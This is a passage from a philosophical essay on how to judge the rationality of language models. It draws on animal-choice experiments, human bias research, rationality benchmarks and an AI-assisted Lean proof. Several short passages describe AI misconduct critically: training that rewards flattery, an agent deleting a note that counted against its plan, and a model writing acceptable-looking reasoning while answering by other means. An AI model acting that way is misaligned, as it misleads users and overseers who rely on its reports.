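| 50 | 2.0 | 5.0 |

The baker does better to take into account which day it was when she has fifty weeks of records, but to ignore it when she has only four. Take-the-best can have the same kind of advantage over a method that estimates an exact weight for every cue, because it only has to learn the order of the cues and which way each one points.

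With four weeks of records, the baker could do slightly better than ignoring the day completely. Moving about a quarter of the way from the weekend average towards the Saturday average would reduce her error to 15.5. To calculate that fraction she would need to know how much the two days really differ, though a reasonable guess might be good enough. The example therefore shows that taking sparse data at face value is a mistake, but not that discarding information is better than giving it a suitably small weight.

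The baker's advantage comes from having few records, not from the limits of her brain. A program with the same four weeks of records should also ignore the day, however fast it runs, but with fifty weeks it should take the day into account. A simple rule that suits people can therefore also suit a machine that faces the same problem with equally little data.

### Natural selection as a source of standards

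Gigerenzer and Todd's approach requires a measure of success. The examples above used accuracy, but a mind does more than estimate populations and sales. The psychologist Leda Cosmides and the anthropologist John Tooby argue that natural selection supplies the measure for human beings.

Cosmides and Tooby start from the ordinary idea that a choice is rational if it is well designed to achieve a goal. Zigzagging across a field is a bad way to reach the other side but a good way to escape a predator. Mathematicians, scientists and economists developed logic and probability theory for goals of their own, such as producing scientific knowledge. Those goals played no part in shaping the human mind, so they see no reason to judge its rationality by these theories. Instead, they think we should work out which problems our hunter-gatherer ancestors repeatedly faced and what information those ancestors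 had. On their view, human reasoning is rational if it is well suited to solving one of those problems with that information.

Cosmides and Tooby compare many psychological experiments to sodium streetlights. A green car looks green at noon and at sunset, because human vision corrects for changes in sunlight, but it looks brown under a sodium lamp. They argue that percentages are similarly unnatural for human reasoning. People told that 4% of the trees in an orchard are apple trees with red fruit and 36% are cherry trees with red fruit do badly at working out the chance that a tree with red fruit is an apple tree. But most people can work it out if told that 5 of the 50 trees with red fruit are apple trees, because our ancestors came across trees one at a time and could count them.

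This may explain why people make an error, but it does not show that they reasoned correctly. Someone who misreads a medical test because the doctor gave the result as a percentage still has a false belief about their health. What selection favours can also differ from what a person wants. A strong taste for fatty food helped our ancestors survive when food was scarce, but it can harm someone who wants to stay healthy and can easily get such food. Cosmides and Tooby start from the idea that rational choices achieve goals, but their standard measures how well a mind served reproduction in the past, and reproduction may not be a goal of the person we are judging.

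Language models did not evolve by natural selection, and the closest equivalent in their history is training. Both processes keep changes that improve performance on some measure, and both can produce habits that do harm in other settings. But developers train a model because they want it to do something, so they can say it has gone wrong if it does well in training but fails to do what they wanted. Nobody can make the same judgment on behalf of evolution, because natural selection has no purpose.

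### Standards of rationality for other animals

Biologists have long applied standards of rationality to other species, so their work is a useful precedent for applying them to machines. The biologist Alex Kacelnik distinguishes three meanings of "rational". Psychologists and philosophers usually mean that a belief or action results from good reasoning. Economists mean that an agent's choices are consistent, as if it were maximising something. Biologists can mean that behaviour promotes the survival of an animal's genes in the conditions in which its species evolved.

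A bird could be rational in the economic and biological senses without reasoning. The economic sense is the easiest to apply to machines because it requires only a record of choices. Applying the psychological sense requires some knowledge of how a machine reaches its answers, and applying the biological sense requires a substitute for genes.

Researchers need to be careful when applying even a test of consistency to a new species. Someone might prefer lamb to ice cream before dinner, ice cream to coffee straight afterwards, and coffee to lamb a few minutes later. These preferences are circular, but the person is not irrational, because they were hungry for the first choice and full for the last. Schuck-Paim, Pompilio and Kacelnik (2004), in *State-Dependent Decisions Cause Apparent Violations of Rationality in Animal Choice*, tested whether hunger could also explain some apparently irrational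 choices by animals.

In earlier experiments, adding an inferior third option, called a decoy, changed animals' preferences between two better ones. Researchers took this as a sign of irrationality, since a bad option that an animal can refuse shouldn't affect how it ranks the other two. But experimenters can't tell animals what the options are, as they can with people, so the animals have to learn by trying them, and eating from the decoy may change how hungry they are.

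The experimenters trained starlings to peck coloured keys that delivered food after a delay, followed by a 60-second break. The option names below are descriptive labels, and the last column includes the break.

| Option | Units of food | Delay | Units per second of delay | Units per minute overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 5 | 10 seconds | 0.5 | 4.3 |
| Quick | 2 | 4 seconds | 0.5 | 1.9 |
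| Slow decoy | 5 | 20 seconds | 0.25 | 3.8 |
| Small decoy | 1 | 4 seconds | 0.25 | 0.9 |

If birds judge options by comparing them with one another, the slow decoy should make Large more attractive, because Large gives the same amount of food sooner. The small decoy should do the same for Quick. Hunger should have the opposite effect. Birds that train with the small decoy get less food, so they should be hungrier and choose Large more often, because extra food is worth more to a hungry bird.

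Schuck-Paim and colleagues first gave ten birds free food to imitate the effect of each decoy on their intake, without using the decoys. The birds' preference for Large was significantly stronger when they received less free food. Twelve other birds then trained with each decoy in turn, for 20 sessions each. Six received extra food so that their total intake was the same with both decoys, and the other six did not.

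The six birds without extra food tended to choose Large more often after training with the small decoy, as the hunger explanation predicts. If the decoys made no difference, chance would produce a result at least this strong about 6% of the time, so the evidence is not conclusive. Schuck-Paim and colleagues found no significant difference between the decoys in the group with equal intake. Adding a decoy to the menu while intake stayed the same did not significantly change either group's preference between Large and Quick.

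With only six birds in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a small effect of the decoys. The direction of the change is more persuasive, because it was the opposite of what the comparison theory predicts. Schuck-Paim and colleagues suggest that hunger might explain an earlier result with grey jays, though they don't claim that it explains every inconsistency in animals. Before the final test, one group of jays had collected about 62 raisins each and the other about 25. The second group was more willing to go deep into a tube for a larger reward, perhaps because it had less food stored.

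This kind of excuse is easier to rule out for a language model than for a bird. An examiner can start two copies of the same model with the same preceding text and show them different menus. If their choices differ systematically, an earlier difference in their state can't be the reason. But the menu itself may still carry information. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes models in which an animal's current options indicate what food will be available soon, so choices that violate transitivity can bring in the most food over time.

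### Good habits in the wrong place

In other experiments, starlings did lose food through their choices. In *Irrational choice and the value of information*, Vasconcelos, Monteiro and Kacelnik (2015) gave six starlings a choice between two options, each followed by a ten-second wait. One produced food 20% of the time and showed the bird at once whether food was coming. The other produced food 50% of the time but left the bird uncertain until the wait ended. The birds could not act on the information, yet they came to choose the informative option 99.9% of the time and so gave up 60% of the food they could have had. They still preferred it when its chance of food fell to 10%.

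The birds understood the signals. Given a direct choice, they picked the signal for certain food over a signal for a 50% chance of food more than 80% of the time. When the information came only just before the outcome, they no longer strongly preferred the informative option.

Vasconcelos and colleagues explain this as a habit that works in the wild. When a predator sees that its prey is certain to escape, it gives up and looks for something else, so finding out early saves it time. In the laboratory, the bird had to wait the full ten seconds anyway.

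This explanation also assumes that starlings leave out search time when they compare two options side by side. Suppose it takes *s* seconds to find new prey and ten seconds to complete a chase. A predator that abandons hopeless chases immediately gets 0.2/(*s* + 2) meals per second from the informative prey and 0.5/(*s* + 10) from the other kind, so the informative prey is better only if *s* is less than about 3.3. Vasconcelos and colleagues assume that starlings leave out search time because their way of choosing is adapted to meeting prey one at a time. The habit would then do little harm in the wild as long as side-by-side choices are rare.

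### The environment that shaped language models

Cognitive scientists have used the same approach to predict where language models will fail. *Embers of Autoregression* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of Clark's nutcracker, a bird that stores thousands of seeds a year and does better on tests of spatial memory than scrub jays, which depend much less on stored seeds. The paper argues that a language model's counterpart to finding seeds is autoregression, which means predicting the next word of a text. Developers then use the model for other tasks, where it can fail, much as human beings get back pain from walking upright on a spine that evolved for life on four legs.

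Their main prediction follows from Bayes' theorem, the rule for combining evidence with what was likely beforehand. A model that looks for the most probable output, given its input, is in effect looking for the output with the highest value of

P(input | output) × P(output).

The first factor measures how well an answer fits the question, and the second measures how common that answer is as a piece of text. In a task with only one correct answer, the first factor should be zero for every other answer, so the second shouldn't matter. But a model's estimates are never perfect. Suppose a model is decoding a message and estimates that "chanted" fits the letters 10 times better than "changed" does. If "changed" is 100 times more common in that kind of sentence, the model will favour "changed" by 10 to 1.

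McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *Embers of autoregression show how large language models are shaped*, tested five models on 11 tasks and found such errors. GPT-4 replaced "chanted" with "changed" in "their names were chanted for security reasons". It decoded a simple cipher correctly 51% of the time when the answer was a likely sentence, but only 13% when the answer was an unlikely string of words. For reversing a list of words, the figures were 97% and 53%.

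GPT-4's accuracy also depended on how common the task was. The cipher moves every letter a fixed number of places through the alphabet, and people on the internet mostly use shifts of 1, 3 or 13. GPT-4 was right at least half the time on those three shifts and less than 3% of the time on each of the others. A person who can decode a shift of 13 can presumably decode a shift of 12, so someone designing a test for people would have little reason to include both.

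These figures are for GPT-4, which is several generations out of date. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, repeated some of the tests on o1-preview, an early OpenAI model trained to reason at length before answering. It did much better overall, but its accuracy on the cipher still ranged from 47% for the least likely answers to 92% for the most likely. On most tasks, it did about equally well on the common and rare versions until the researchers made the tasks harder. Even when its accuracy was nearly identical, it sometimes used far more tokens on the rare version, for instance when it formed acronyms from the second letters of words instead of the first.

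*Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) still uses the GPT-4 results to illustrate how a system's training objective can predict its behaviour. It is less clear how far the prediction holds for current models. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) describes a related dispute. The computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati suspects that reasoning models work by "approximate retrieval", finding and combining patterns from their training text. Responding to a different set of critical experiments, Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI says that models from GPT-5.5 onwards no longer have the fault identified in those experiments.

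By then an OpenAI model had solved a famous open problem in mathematics, so a tendency to favour familiar text doesn't confine models to familiar answers. McCoy and colleagues claimed that some tasks are harder than others for a language model, not that models can give only familiar answers. Their claim can remain true as models get better at both the easier and the harder tasks.

### Which environment counts?

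The tendency that makes a model write "changed" for "chanted" is useful in most ordinary text, where a strange word is often a typing error, but not when a user needs to know exactly what a coded message says. The model's behaviour fits the text it learned from but not the user's task, so we can't use ecological rationality to judge whether the model is rational until we specify which environment it should fit.

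In the spirit of Cosmides and Tooby, we could judge a model by how well it fits its training environment, but this standard is far too lenient. Every thoroughly trained model would do well by it, and we could blame any failure in use on an unnatural task. It could even count bad behaviour as good. If developers reward a model for answers that human raters like, and the raters like flattery, a flattering model fits its training environment very well.

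The environment in which people use the model is a better choice, because its mistakes do damage there. But people use a general-purpose model in many environments. A novelist may want it to write likely-sounding sentences, while a codebreaker needs it to reproduce unlikely ones. Someone therefore has to specify the tasks, how often each one comes up and what counts as success. Russell and Subramanian's bounded optimality requires the same information. Ecological rationality doesn't supply it, but it does add an explanation of why a method that succeeds in one environment fails in another.

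Human surroundings have no special status under this standard. They matter for a machine that works in them, such as a household robot, but may be irrelevant to one that screens chemical compounds. Researchers who use a test from human psychology on a machine should therefore check whether the problem resembles anything the machine will have to do.

Changing either the agent or its surroundings can repair a poor fit. For people, Cosmides and Tooby advise changing the environment, by giving patients counts instead of percentages, because nobody can redesign the human brain. Developers can change a model's environment too. McCoy and colleagues suggest giving it a tool that runs code, so that it can decode a cipher without relying on how likely the answer sounds. But developers can also retrain the model on the tasks it gets wrong.

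## Which limits count, and whose

If rationality requires only what an agent is able to do, then giving a model a tool that runs code changes both what it can do and what rationality requires of it. We therefore need to know which of an agent's limits excuse its mistakes, and philosophers disagree about this even for people.

### Why limited memory is an excuse and bias is not

In *Why Ideal Epistemology?*, Carr observes that we sort human weaknesses into two groups. Some, such as limited memory, slow processing and limited computing power, lower the standard of rationality, so nobody is irrational for failing to do what these limits rule out. We count others, such as delusional reasoning, overoptimism and an inflated opinion of one's own driving, as irrational in themselves, so they don't lower the standard. Confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence that fits what one already believes,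 belongs in the second group, even though it is about as common among people as a poor memory.

One answer is that the excusable limits are universal, whereas biases vary across cultures. Carr replies that many biases are just as universal. Universality also seems to be the wrong test. Suppose Fictional Lagrange, who infers the four-square theorem directly from the axioms of arithmetic, turned out to be real. The inability to make such inferences would no longer be universal, but it still wouldn't make the rest of us irrational. This is a problem for a species-centred standard, which excuses a limit because it is typical of the species.

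Another answer is that people can reduce their biases, while any finite creature will always have a finite memory. But people can also improve their memories by repeating facts or inventing mnemonics, and they can get better at deduction with practice. They can make their memories worse, too, as in an experiment by Macrae and MacLeod that the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes. Participants saw 20 facts about a fictional island, and half the participants then practised ten of the facts. They remembered those ten better than the other participants did, but remembered the remaining ten worse. So what people can recall depends partly on what they decide to study.

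Carr finds no obvious cutoff for deduction either. We expect everyone to infer "it is raining" from "it is raining and cold", and nobody to see the four-square theorem at a glance. Many inferences fall between these two in difficulty.

The wording of the two groups may make the difference look clearer than it is. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that "young children cannot run a mile in under four minutes" states a neutral fact, whereas "young children are not excellent runners" makes a judgment. Words such as "delusional" and "inflated" also contain a judgment. Confirmation bias sounds like one more limit on attention if we say only that someone spends more time on evidence that fits their beliefs. A developer could describe a model's faults in the same neutral way and make them all sound excusable.

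Carr concludes that the line is set by convention, shifts with context, or both. We have too many weaknesses to fight at once, so it helps to agree on which to work on, and criticism is more effective when people can predict it. The line moves easily in everyday talk. For example, we might say it was rational for someone to drive home in the snow, given their inflated opinion of their driving.

Carr also asks why we ignore differences between individuals when we judge beliefs, although we take them into account in ethics. Jeff Bezos may have a duty to give $123 billion to charity, but people who don't have that much money can't have that duty. Yet we don't excuse a conspiracy theorist for being unusually prone to conspiracy theories. Carr again attributes this to convention, since people could hardly coordinate on a standard that required them to know each individual's psychology.

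That explanation is weaker for machines. Copies of a language model with the same weights start with the same abilities, so what a developer learns by testing one copy on thousands of problems applies to all of them. A standard fitted to one model is therefore much more practical than one fitted to one person.

### A single rationality that depends on real limits

Thorstad thinks there is a principled line, even if it isn't perfectly sharp. Most philosophers accept that some ignorance is blameworthy and some isn't, although many are unsure where to draw the line. He proposes that we hold fixed an agent's cognitive architecture, meaning the features of its mind that stay constant over time and across tasks. For example, the capacity of a person's working memory is part of their architecture, but the beliefs in it at a given moment are not. Nobody can change their architecture at the moment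 of choice.

This proposal sorts most of Carr's examples correctly. Speed and storage capacity are architectural, so they lower the standard. Unreliable shortcuts don't, because they are strategies and our architecture also allows better ones. An inflated opinion of one's driving is a belief that results from such strategies. Limited memory capacity is an excuse, but forgetting a partner's birthday may not be. Thorstad finds implicit bias harder to classify, partly because researchers disagree about what it is. He means the particular agent's architecture, so individual differences count.

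Thorstad is also sympathetic to a stronger claim, that there is only one kind of rationality and it depends on an agent's real limits. We don't recognise a second kind of rational action that ignores the limits of human strength, so he sees no reason to recognise a second kind of rational thought that ignores the limits of human minds. If he is right, it is false that people ought never to forget any of their evidence. Carr would say that claim is true as long as we don't hold human memory fixed. Thorstad leaves room for a weaker position, on which assessments that take human limits into account are compatible with assessments that ignore them.

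In The Brains Blog's *Inquiry under bounds*, Thorstad complains that standards of pure coherence require the same thing of "toddlers, teenagers, thirty-somethings and toads", although their minds differ greatly. A standard that excused every machine's failures because of human cognitive limits would ignore the same kind of difference.

His definition of architecture is hard to apply to language models, however. Developers usually leave a model's weights unchanged while people are using it. Everything the model learned in training, including its biases, is then constant over time and across tasks, so the definition would excuse every bias. Engineers use "architecture" more narrowly to mean the layout of the network, such as the number of layers and how they connect. If we count only the layout as architecture, we blame the model for everything its training failed to teach it.

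A better test is whether different instructions remove the bias while the weights stay the same. If a model stops favouring evidence for its first guess when a user tells it to look for evidence against it, the bias was a strategy. If no instruction or amount of extra reasoning makes a difference, the bias is more plausibly a limit. We can apply the same test to people, but it is harder to carry out because nobody can run the same person twice from the same starting point.

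### What takes the place of the species?

A language model doesn't belong to a species, so we could judge its rationality against what its weights make possible, what one running copy can do, what is typical of its model family, or what the model can do with its tools. The choice can change whether the same mistake counts as irrational.

Suppose a user asks a model to multiply two 20-digit numbers. Long multiplication takes 400 single-digit multiplications and about as many additions. If the model gets each of these 800 steps right 99.9% of the time, its chance of getting them all right is 0.999⁸⁰⁰, or about 45%. This time it slips and gives a wrong answer. With a calculator, it would only have had to copy the two numbers correctly and read off the result.

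The model could have avoided the mistake with the same weights by repeating the multiplication until two of its answers matched. If its slips are random, two wrong answers will almost never match, so it would nearly always end up with the right answer, after four or five attempts on average. Whether this is worth doing depends on the price of the extra tokens.

A single running copy may not have that choice. If it has no calculator and only enough tokens for one attempt, we can excuse a wrong answer more easily than confidence in that answer. A model that succeeds 45% of the time should warn the user that its answer is more likely wrong than right, at least if it has any way to estimate how often it is wrong.

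Among artificial agents, the model family is the closest thing to a species, but it makes a poor standard. A company may sell a small, fast model and a large, slow one under the same name. If we judge both by what is typical of the family, we blame the small model for failing at something it can't do and excuse the large one for mistakes it could easily avoid. The boundaries of a model family also depend partly on how a company names its products, whereas biologists can investigate the boundaries between species.

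If a model has a calculator but doesn't use it and gets the answer wrong, the error is careless. We would say the same of an accountant who had a calculator on her desk but multiplied 20-digit numbers in her head and got the answer wrong. The limits of human mental arithmetic wouldn't excuse her, because she didn't have to rely on it.

Which limits we should hold fixed depends on why we want a verdict. Someone deciding whether to trust an answer should judge the running copy together with the tools it can use, because that system produced the answer. A developer deciding whether to retrain the model needs to know what the weights can do. Carr would expect this dependence on context. The verdicts aren't arbitrary, though, because the purpose usually gives us a good reason to hold some limits fixed and not others.

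### Limits that somebody chose

People choose some of a model's limits, whereas nobody chose the size of human short-term memory. A company chose how much text the model can take into account, a user may have chosen how long it reasons, and an administrator may have switched off its calculator. The model's abilities may therefore change from one hour to the next. The same multiplication error might be excusable while the calculator is off but careless once it is back on.

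If every limit excused mistakes, whatever its source, developers could make a model look more rational by weakening it. A model with no calculator and room for only one short answer could hardly be at fault for any mistake in long multiplication. We can avoid this result by asking who could have prevented the mistake. If an administrator switched off the calculator, the administrator is responsible for providing one. The developer may be responsible for measuring how often the model makes such mistakes and telling users. The model can still be at fault if it ignores a tool it has, fails to ask for one when it could, or hides its uncertainty.

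Limits on memory need the same treatment. Carr remarks that if people could control what they forget, it would be better to have conventions that sometimes forbade losing information. Someone ordinarily has that control over a machine's memory, because someone decides which records to keep. If an operator deletes old conversations to protect users' privacy, the model isn't irrational for failing to remember them. But if an AI agent manages its own notes and deletes the one that counted against its plan, we can fault it for a gap in memory that might be innocent in a person.

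### When limits make a standard stricter

Limits can excuse a reasoner, but Carr points out that they can also lead us to forbid reasoning that an ideal standard allows. For example, we criticise the fictional Lagrange for a leap that an ideal reasoner is allowed to make.

Carr traced this criticism to our need for shared rules, an idea from the philosopher Sinan Dogramaci. In *Reverse Engineering Epistemic Evaluations*, Dogramaci (2012) asks what purpose the word "irrational" serves. He thinks we ultimately want true beliefs about things that interest us. But many people would criticise a clairvoyant whose visions are reliable but who has no idea that they are. This is puzzling, because the criticism discourages someone who keeps getting things right.

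He answers that praise and criticism push people towards the same basic rules for forming beliefs. Two people who share these rules can act as each other's "epistemic surrogates". If you tell me what you have concluded, I can assume that I would have drawn the same conclusion from your evidence. I then benefit from your time and brainpower without having to see the evidence or repeat the reasoning.

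In a later paper, *Communist Conventions for Deductive Reasoning*, Dogramaci (2013) imagines a team of mathematicians with an unusual member called Peirce. Without proof, Peirce immediately accepts the logical law ((p → q) → p) → p, where the arrow means "if … then". The law is valid. If p is true, the whole conditional is true because its second part is p. If p is false, then p → q counts as true in logic, so (p → q) → p is false, and a conditional with a false first part is true.

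Peirce's teammates can't see this at a glance. If they take his word for it, they risk believing anything anyone tells them. If they wait for a proof that uses rules they accept, his leap has saved them no time. They could check many of his claims until they knew he was reliable, but sharing rules would spare them that work. Once they have confirmed his record, though, Peirce can treat his hunches as a reliable source, and everyone accepts forming beliefs that way.

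Dogramaci thinks our choice of rules is arbitrary for the pursuit of truth. Some systems of logic have Peirce's law as an axiom, and a community that reasoned with it could discover just as much. He compares our rules to the dance that honeybees use as a signal. Another signal would have worked equally well, but bees evolved this one. DeWitt, in *Dogramaci’s Deflationism About Rationality*, argues that a community's need for shared rules doesn't make its choice of rules arbitrary. The community may also have a deeper reason for choosing these rules, for example that nobody could make sense of the world without them.

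Dogramaci doesn't discuss machines, but his view provides a reason to hold them to human rules that doesn't depend on the machines' own limits. Peirce's law might be as obvious to a program as "p or not p" is to us. The program would still be a poor source of information if the people relying on it couldn't tell its good inferences from its bad ones. According to Dogramaci, we have no reason to make exceptions even for someone who will never tell us anything, because exceptions would complicate our judgments for no benefit. The case for holding a machine to our rules is stronger if it regularly answers people's questions.

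The practice works because people dislike criticism and enjoy praise. Dogramaci says his account wouldn't apply to creatures that our evaluations can't influence. Calling a model's answer irrational doesn't change its weights, but developers can reward the model in training for reasoning that people accept. The model might then learn to write out acceptable steps while reaching its answers in some other way. Tebben and Waterman (2014), in *Epistemic Free Riders and Reasons to Trust Testimony*, object that Dogramaci's practice is vulnerable to free riders. Such a model would be a free rider, because people would trust it as if it followed our rules when it didn't.

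### A proof that nobody has time to read

On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He found it with the company's AI model Claude. The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, reports that written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. At ten pages a day, a person would need over 68 years to read that many.

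Like Fictional Lagrange, Claude and Alpöge reached a correct conclusion in a way that other people couldn't follow. But Fictional Lagrange gives no steps, whereas the Lean proof includes every step, and each one follows rules that people have agreed on. Human readers could check any one step but don't have time to check them all.

The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), published the day after the release, certifies the proof as correct on four grounds. Experts had already vetted the formal statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib, the mathematical library that the proof builds on. Dozens of people had compiled the code without errors. Two independent tools had confirmed that the theorem it proves is exactly Mathlib's statement. Several proof checkers had accepted the proof, including two that have been proved, based on set theory, never to accept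 a false one. Rubinstein's *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports a separate check in which all 175,187 files compiled and the main theorems depended only on Lean's three standard axioms.

A checker like this weakens Dogramaci's reason for excluding Peirce. Peirce was no help to his team because his colleagues had to prove his claims themselves before they could use them. If a computer can check in a day what a person couldn't read in decades, a reasoner with strange methods is worth listening to as long as it can produce a proof. Mathematicians don't have to approve of how Claude thought of a step, or even know. Claude could have made leaps as wild as Lagrange's and filled in the missing steps later.

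People still need to share some rules, but rules for checking a result can be enough, and the machine can use any method to find it. People chose the rules of Lean's logic. They also had to agree that the formal statement expresses what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis, because a checker will accept a valid proof of the wrong theorem.

Human-style reasoning doesn't guarantee correctness either. Torres reports that a 940-page human-written draft proof of the same hypothesis, by Alessandro Masullo, appeared at about the same time. Within hours, readers using AI models reported problems in it.

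A checker can confirm that the theorem is true, but it can't give mathematicians the ideas behind the proof. Rubinstein has drafted a 265-page guide in a more traditional style, with the help of several AI models. The November 22 version still relied on thirteen hypotheses that weren't proved in the guide. Human limits are a sensible standard for an explanation like this, since it fails if people can't follow it, but a much less sensible one for the search that found the proof.

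### Questions without a checker

Few questions outside mathematics have a checker like Lean. A doctor may want to know whether a headache is a sign of something serious, or an investor whether a company will fail. The evidence can support an answer to either question without guaranteeing it, so no program can certify the answer by checking the reasoning.

One of Carr's examples shows why shared rules still help. Suppose one person has to see 23 quokkas (small Australian marsupials) with black noses, and none without, before they are 80% confident that all quokkas have black noses, while someone else needs to see only 19. There may be no fact about which of them is right, but each can easily misunderstand the other. If a machine needed only five quokkas, people who heard it was 80% confident would assume it had much more evidence than it did. It would be more useful if it were about as cautious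 as the people it advised, or if it told them how many quokkas it had seen.

The alternative is to rely on a track record. Dogramaci thinks this is too inefficient for general use, because someone has to find out the right answers independently before they can check an informant's claims. Establishing a track record takes less work for machines. If a model's true error rate were 1%, it would have only about a 5% chance of passing 300 independent test cases without a mistake. A clean run of 300 is therefore good evidence that its error rate on cases of that kind is below 1%. That evidence applies to every copy of the model that has the same weights and works under the same conditions, whereas the same amount of testing on a human expert gives evidence about only one person.

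A model's track record may not carry over to a new version of the model or to a different kind of question. Some questions also come up too rarely for anyone to build a record, or take decades to settle. A program that forecasts tomorrow's rain can build up 300 checked forecasts in less than a year, but one that advises a government on whether to go to war can't build a comparable record. Its users have to judge its advice by the reasons it gives, so it has to give reasons that people know how to assess.

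## How language models score on tests of human rationality

Psychologists and economists have devised many tests that show where people reason badly, and researchers now give the same tests to language models. *Rationality Check! Benchmarking the Rationality of Large Language Models* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2025), one of the broadest attempts, tested 20 models in six areas: psychology, cognitive science, decision-making, economics, game theory and collective rationality (how well a group does together). Most of the questions came from published experiments and questionnaires, and the researchers told each model to act like a survey participant.

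Zhou and colleagues converted the answers to scores from 0 to 1, where 1 is the most rational, and took human scores from earlier publications. The table shows some of their cognitive science results for people, GPT-4o and two models trained to reason at length before answering, OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1. All three models are now several generations old.

| Test | People | GPT-4o | o1 | DeepSeek-R1 |
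|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitive reflection | 0.21 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Selection task, abstract rule | 0.19 | 0.33 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Selection task, social rule | 0.44 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Finding the odd one out among sets of letters | 0.64 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.87 |
| Deduction | 0.84 | 0.69 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Avoiding the illusion of control | 0.59 | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Average of all 17 scores | 0.58 | 0.68 | 0.77 | 0.75 |

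In one question on the cognitive reflection test, a patch of lily pads doubles in size every day and covers a lake in 48 days, and the test-taker must say how long it took to cover half the lake. The right answer is 47 days, but 24 is tempting. o1 and DeepSeek-R1 did much worse than people on the illusion of control, the tendency to overestimate one's influence on events. Training a model to reason at length did not always raise its average score. DeepSeek-V3, which lacks that training, averaged 0.79.

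### What the benchmark counts as rational

The benchmark never uses the typical human answer as the standard of correctness, so resembling people does not in itself raise a model's score. The human scores are only a baseline. But the standard of correctness varies between items, and some items have little to do with any formal norm.

Many of the correct answers on these tests follow from logic, probability or plain fact. In one item, John is chosen at random from a study of 995 nurses and 5 doctors. He lives in a nice house in a fancy neighbourhood and invests a lot of time in his career. By Bayes' theorem, John is more likely to be a doctor than a nurse only if that description is over 199 times as common among doctors as among nurses. The selection task and the Linda problem, in which people break the conjunction rule, also have answers of this kind.

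Other items are questionnaires on which models describe themselves. A model scores as more rational if it agrees with statements such as "I frequently examine my feelings", though no theorem shows that a rational agent must frequently examine its feelings. Four of the 17 scores in the cognitive science average come from questionnaires about styles of thinking. Leaving them out changes the averages little, raising o1's from 0.77 to 0.80 and lowering the human average by 0.01. In psychology, however, all the scores come from questionnaires.

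The items on risk are harder to defend. Zhou and colleagues count a model as more rational if it says it avoids risks, but also if it is less averse to losses. One of their questions on loss aversion offers a 50% chance of winning $80 and a 50% chance of losing $50. A model that turned down every gamble would therefore gain marks on the first measure and lose them on the second. Expected utility theory allows an agent to be cautious or bold, as long as its preferences are consistent.

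In the game theory tests, copies of the same model play each other, and the score measures how close they come to a Nash equilibrium, in which each player's choice is the best response to the other's. In the benchmark's Prisoner's Dilemma, each player earns 40 points in a round if both cooperate and 25 if both betray. Over a fixed ten rounds, two models that always betray each other earn 250 points each and get a perfect score, while two that always cooperate earn 400 each and score zero. When the game has no fixed end, Zhou and colleagues classify it as a test of collective rationality and score the models by the points they earn, so cooperation counts as rational.

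Only one model, Google's text-bison, beat the human average in game theory, by 0.78 to 0.72. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the games are too complex for most models. But some of the low scores may come from models cooperating, which can be a stable outcome for players with limited memory, according to Neyman's theorem. The benchmark's norm for the ten-round game is an ideal standard that does not account for such limits.

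### Human errors that newer models avoid

Early studies found more human-like mistakes. Marcel Binz and Eric Schulz (2023) found that GPT-3 passed some psychological tasks and failed others in human-like ways, according to *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models* (2026). In the same year, Thilo Hagendorff and colleagues reported that human-like intuitive errors had emerged in language models but disappeared in ChatGPT. They tested OpenAI's models from GPT-1 onwards, and GPT-4 got over 90% of the answers right, according to Avena, Bet and Busoni's *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (2026).

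Avena and colleagues also gave classic tests to the latest commercial models and found that these no longer made the errors that earlier studies had reported. The mistakes of GPT-3 are therefore poor evidence about how current models do on the same questions. (A model may do well partly because it has seen the questions before, which is a doubt about what the tests measure.)

A species-centred standard can hide large differences in performance between models. People scored only 0.19 on the abstract selection task, so a standard that allows any error most people make would pass both GPT-4o, which scored 0.33, and o1, which scored 1.00. It would also pass a model that failed every time.

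A philosopher who ties the standard to human limits can reply that the mistake was never excusable. People solve the same problem easily when the rule is about postage on an envelope, so they seem to be capable of the reasoning. The philosopher then judges all the models correctly, but only by using the correct answer as the standard for this task, so human performance plays no part in the grading.

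### Errors that people and machines share

Anchoring on a starting number has persisted in language models more than most other human biases. In *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (2026), all seven models shifted their estimates towards the anchor.

*Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents* (2026) reports anchoring in newer models that can search for information. Across ten models, the effect ranged from 7.6 to 66.0 percentage points. It was 9.6 points in Claude Fable 5, 26.0 in Claude Opus 5 and 45.5 in GPT-5.6 Sol. Nine of the ten models had no detectable effect in a passive control condition, so a model can appear free of a bias in one set-up and have a large one in another.

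The evidence on sunk costs is less consistent. People often persist with a failing project because of what they have already spent on it. The tests of search-equipped agents found this effect in six Anthropic and OpenAI models, ranging from 3.6 to 15.0 points. But in *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, all seven models were less inclined to persist after an investment. That study used only five test items for each bias, too few to establish the result firmly. The two studies also used different models and tasks, so it is too early to say whether language models in general make this error.

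Under a species-centred standard, anchoring probably wouldn't count as irrational, since it is typical of people. A shift of 9.6 points would then count the same as one of 45.5, unless the standard also specified how much anchoring is normal for people. Lieder defends human anchoring on the grounds that each further adjustment takes time. That defence wouldn't apply to a model whose bias remained when it had plenty of tokens left.

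### Errors peculiar to machines

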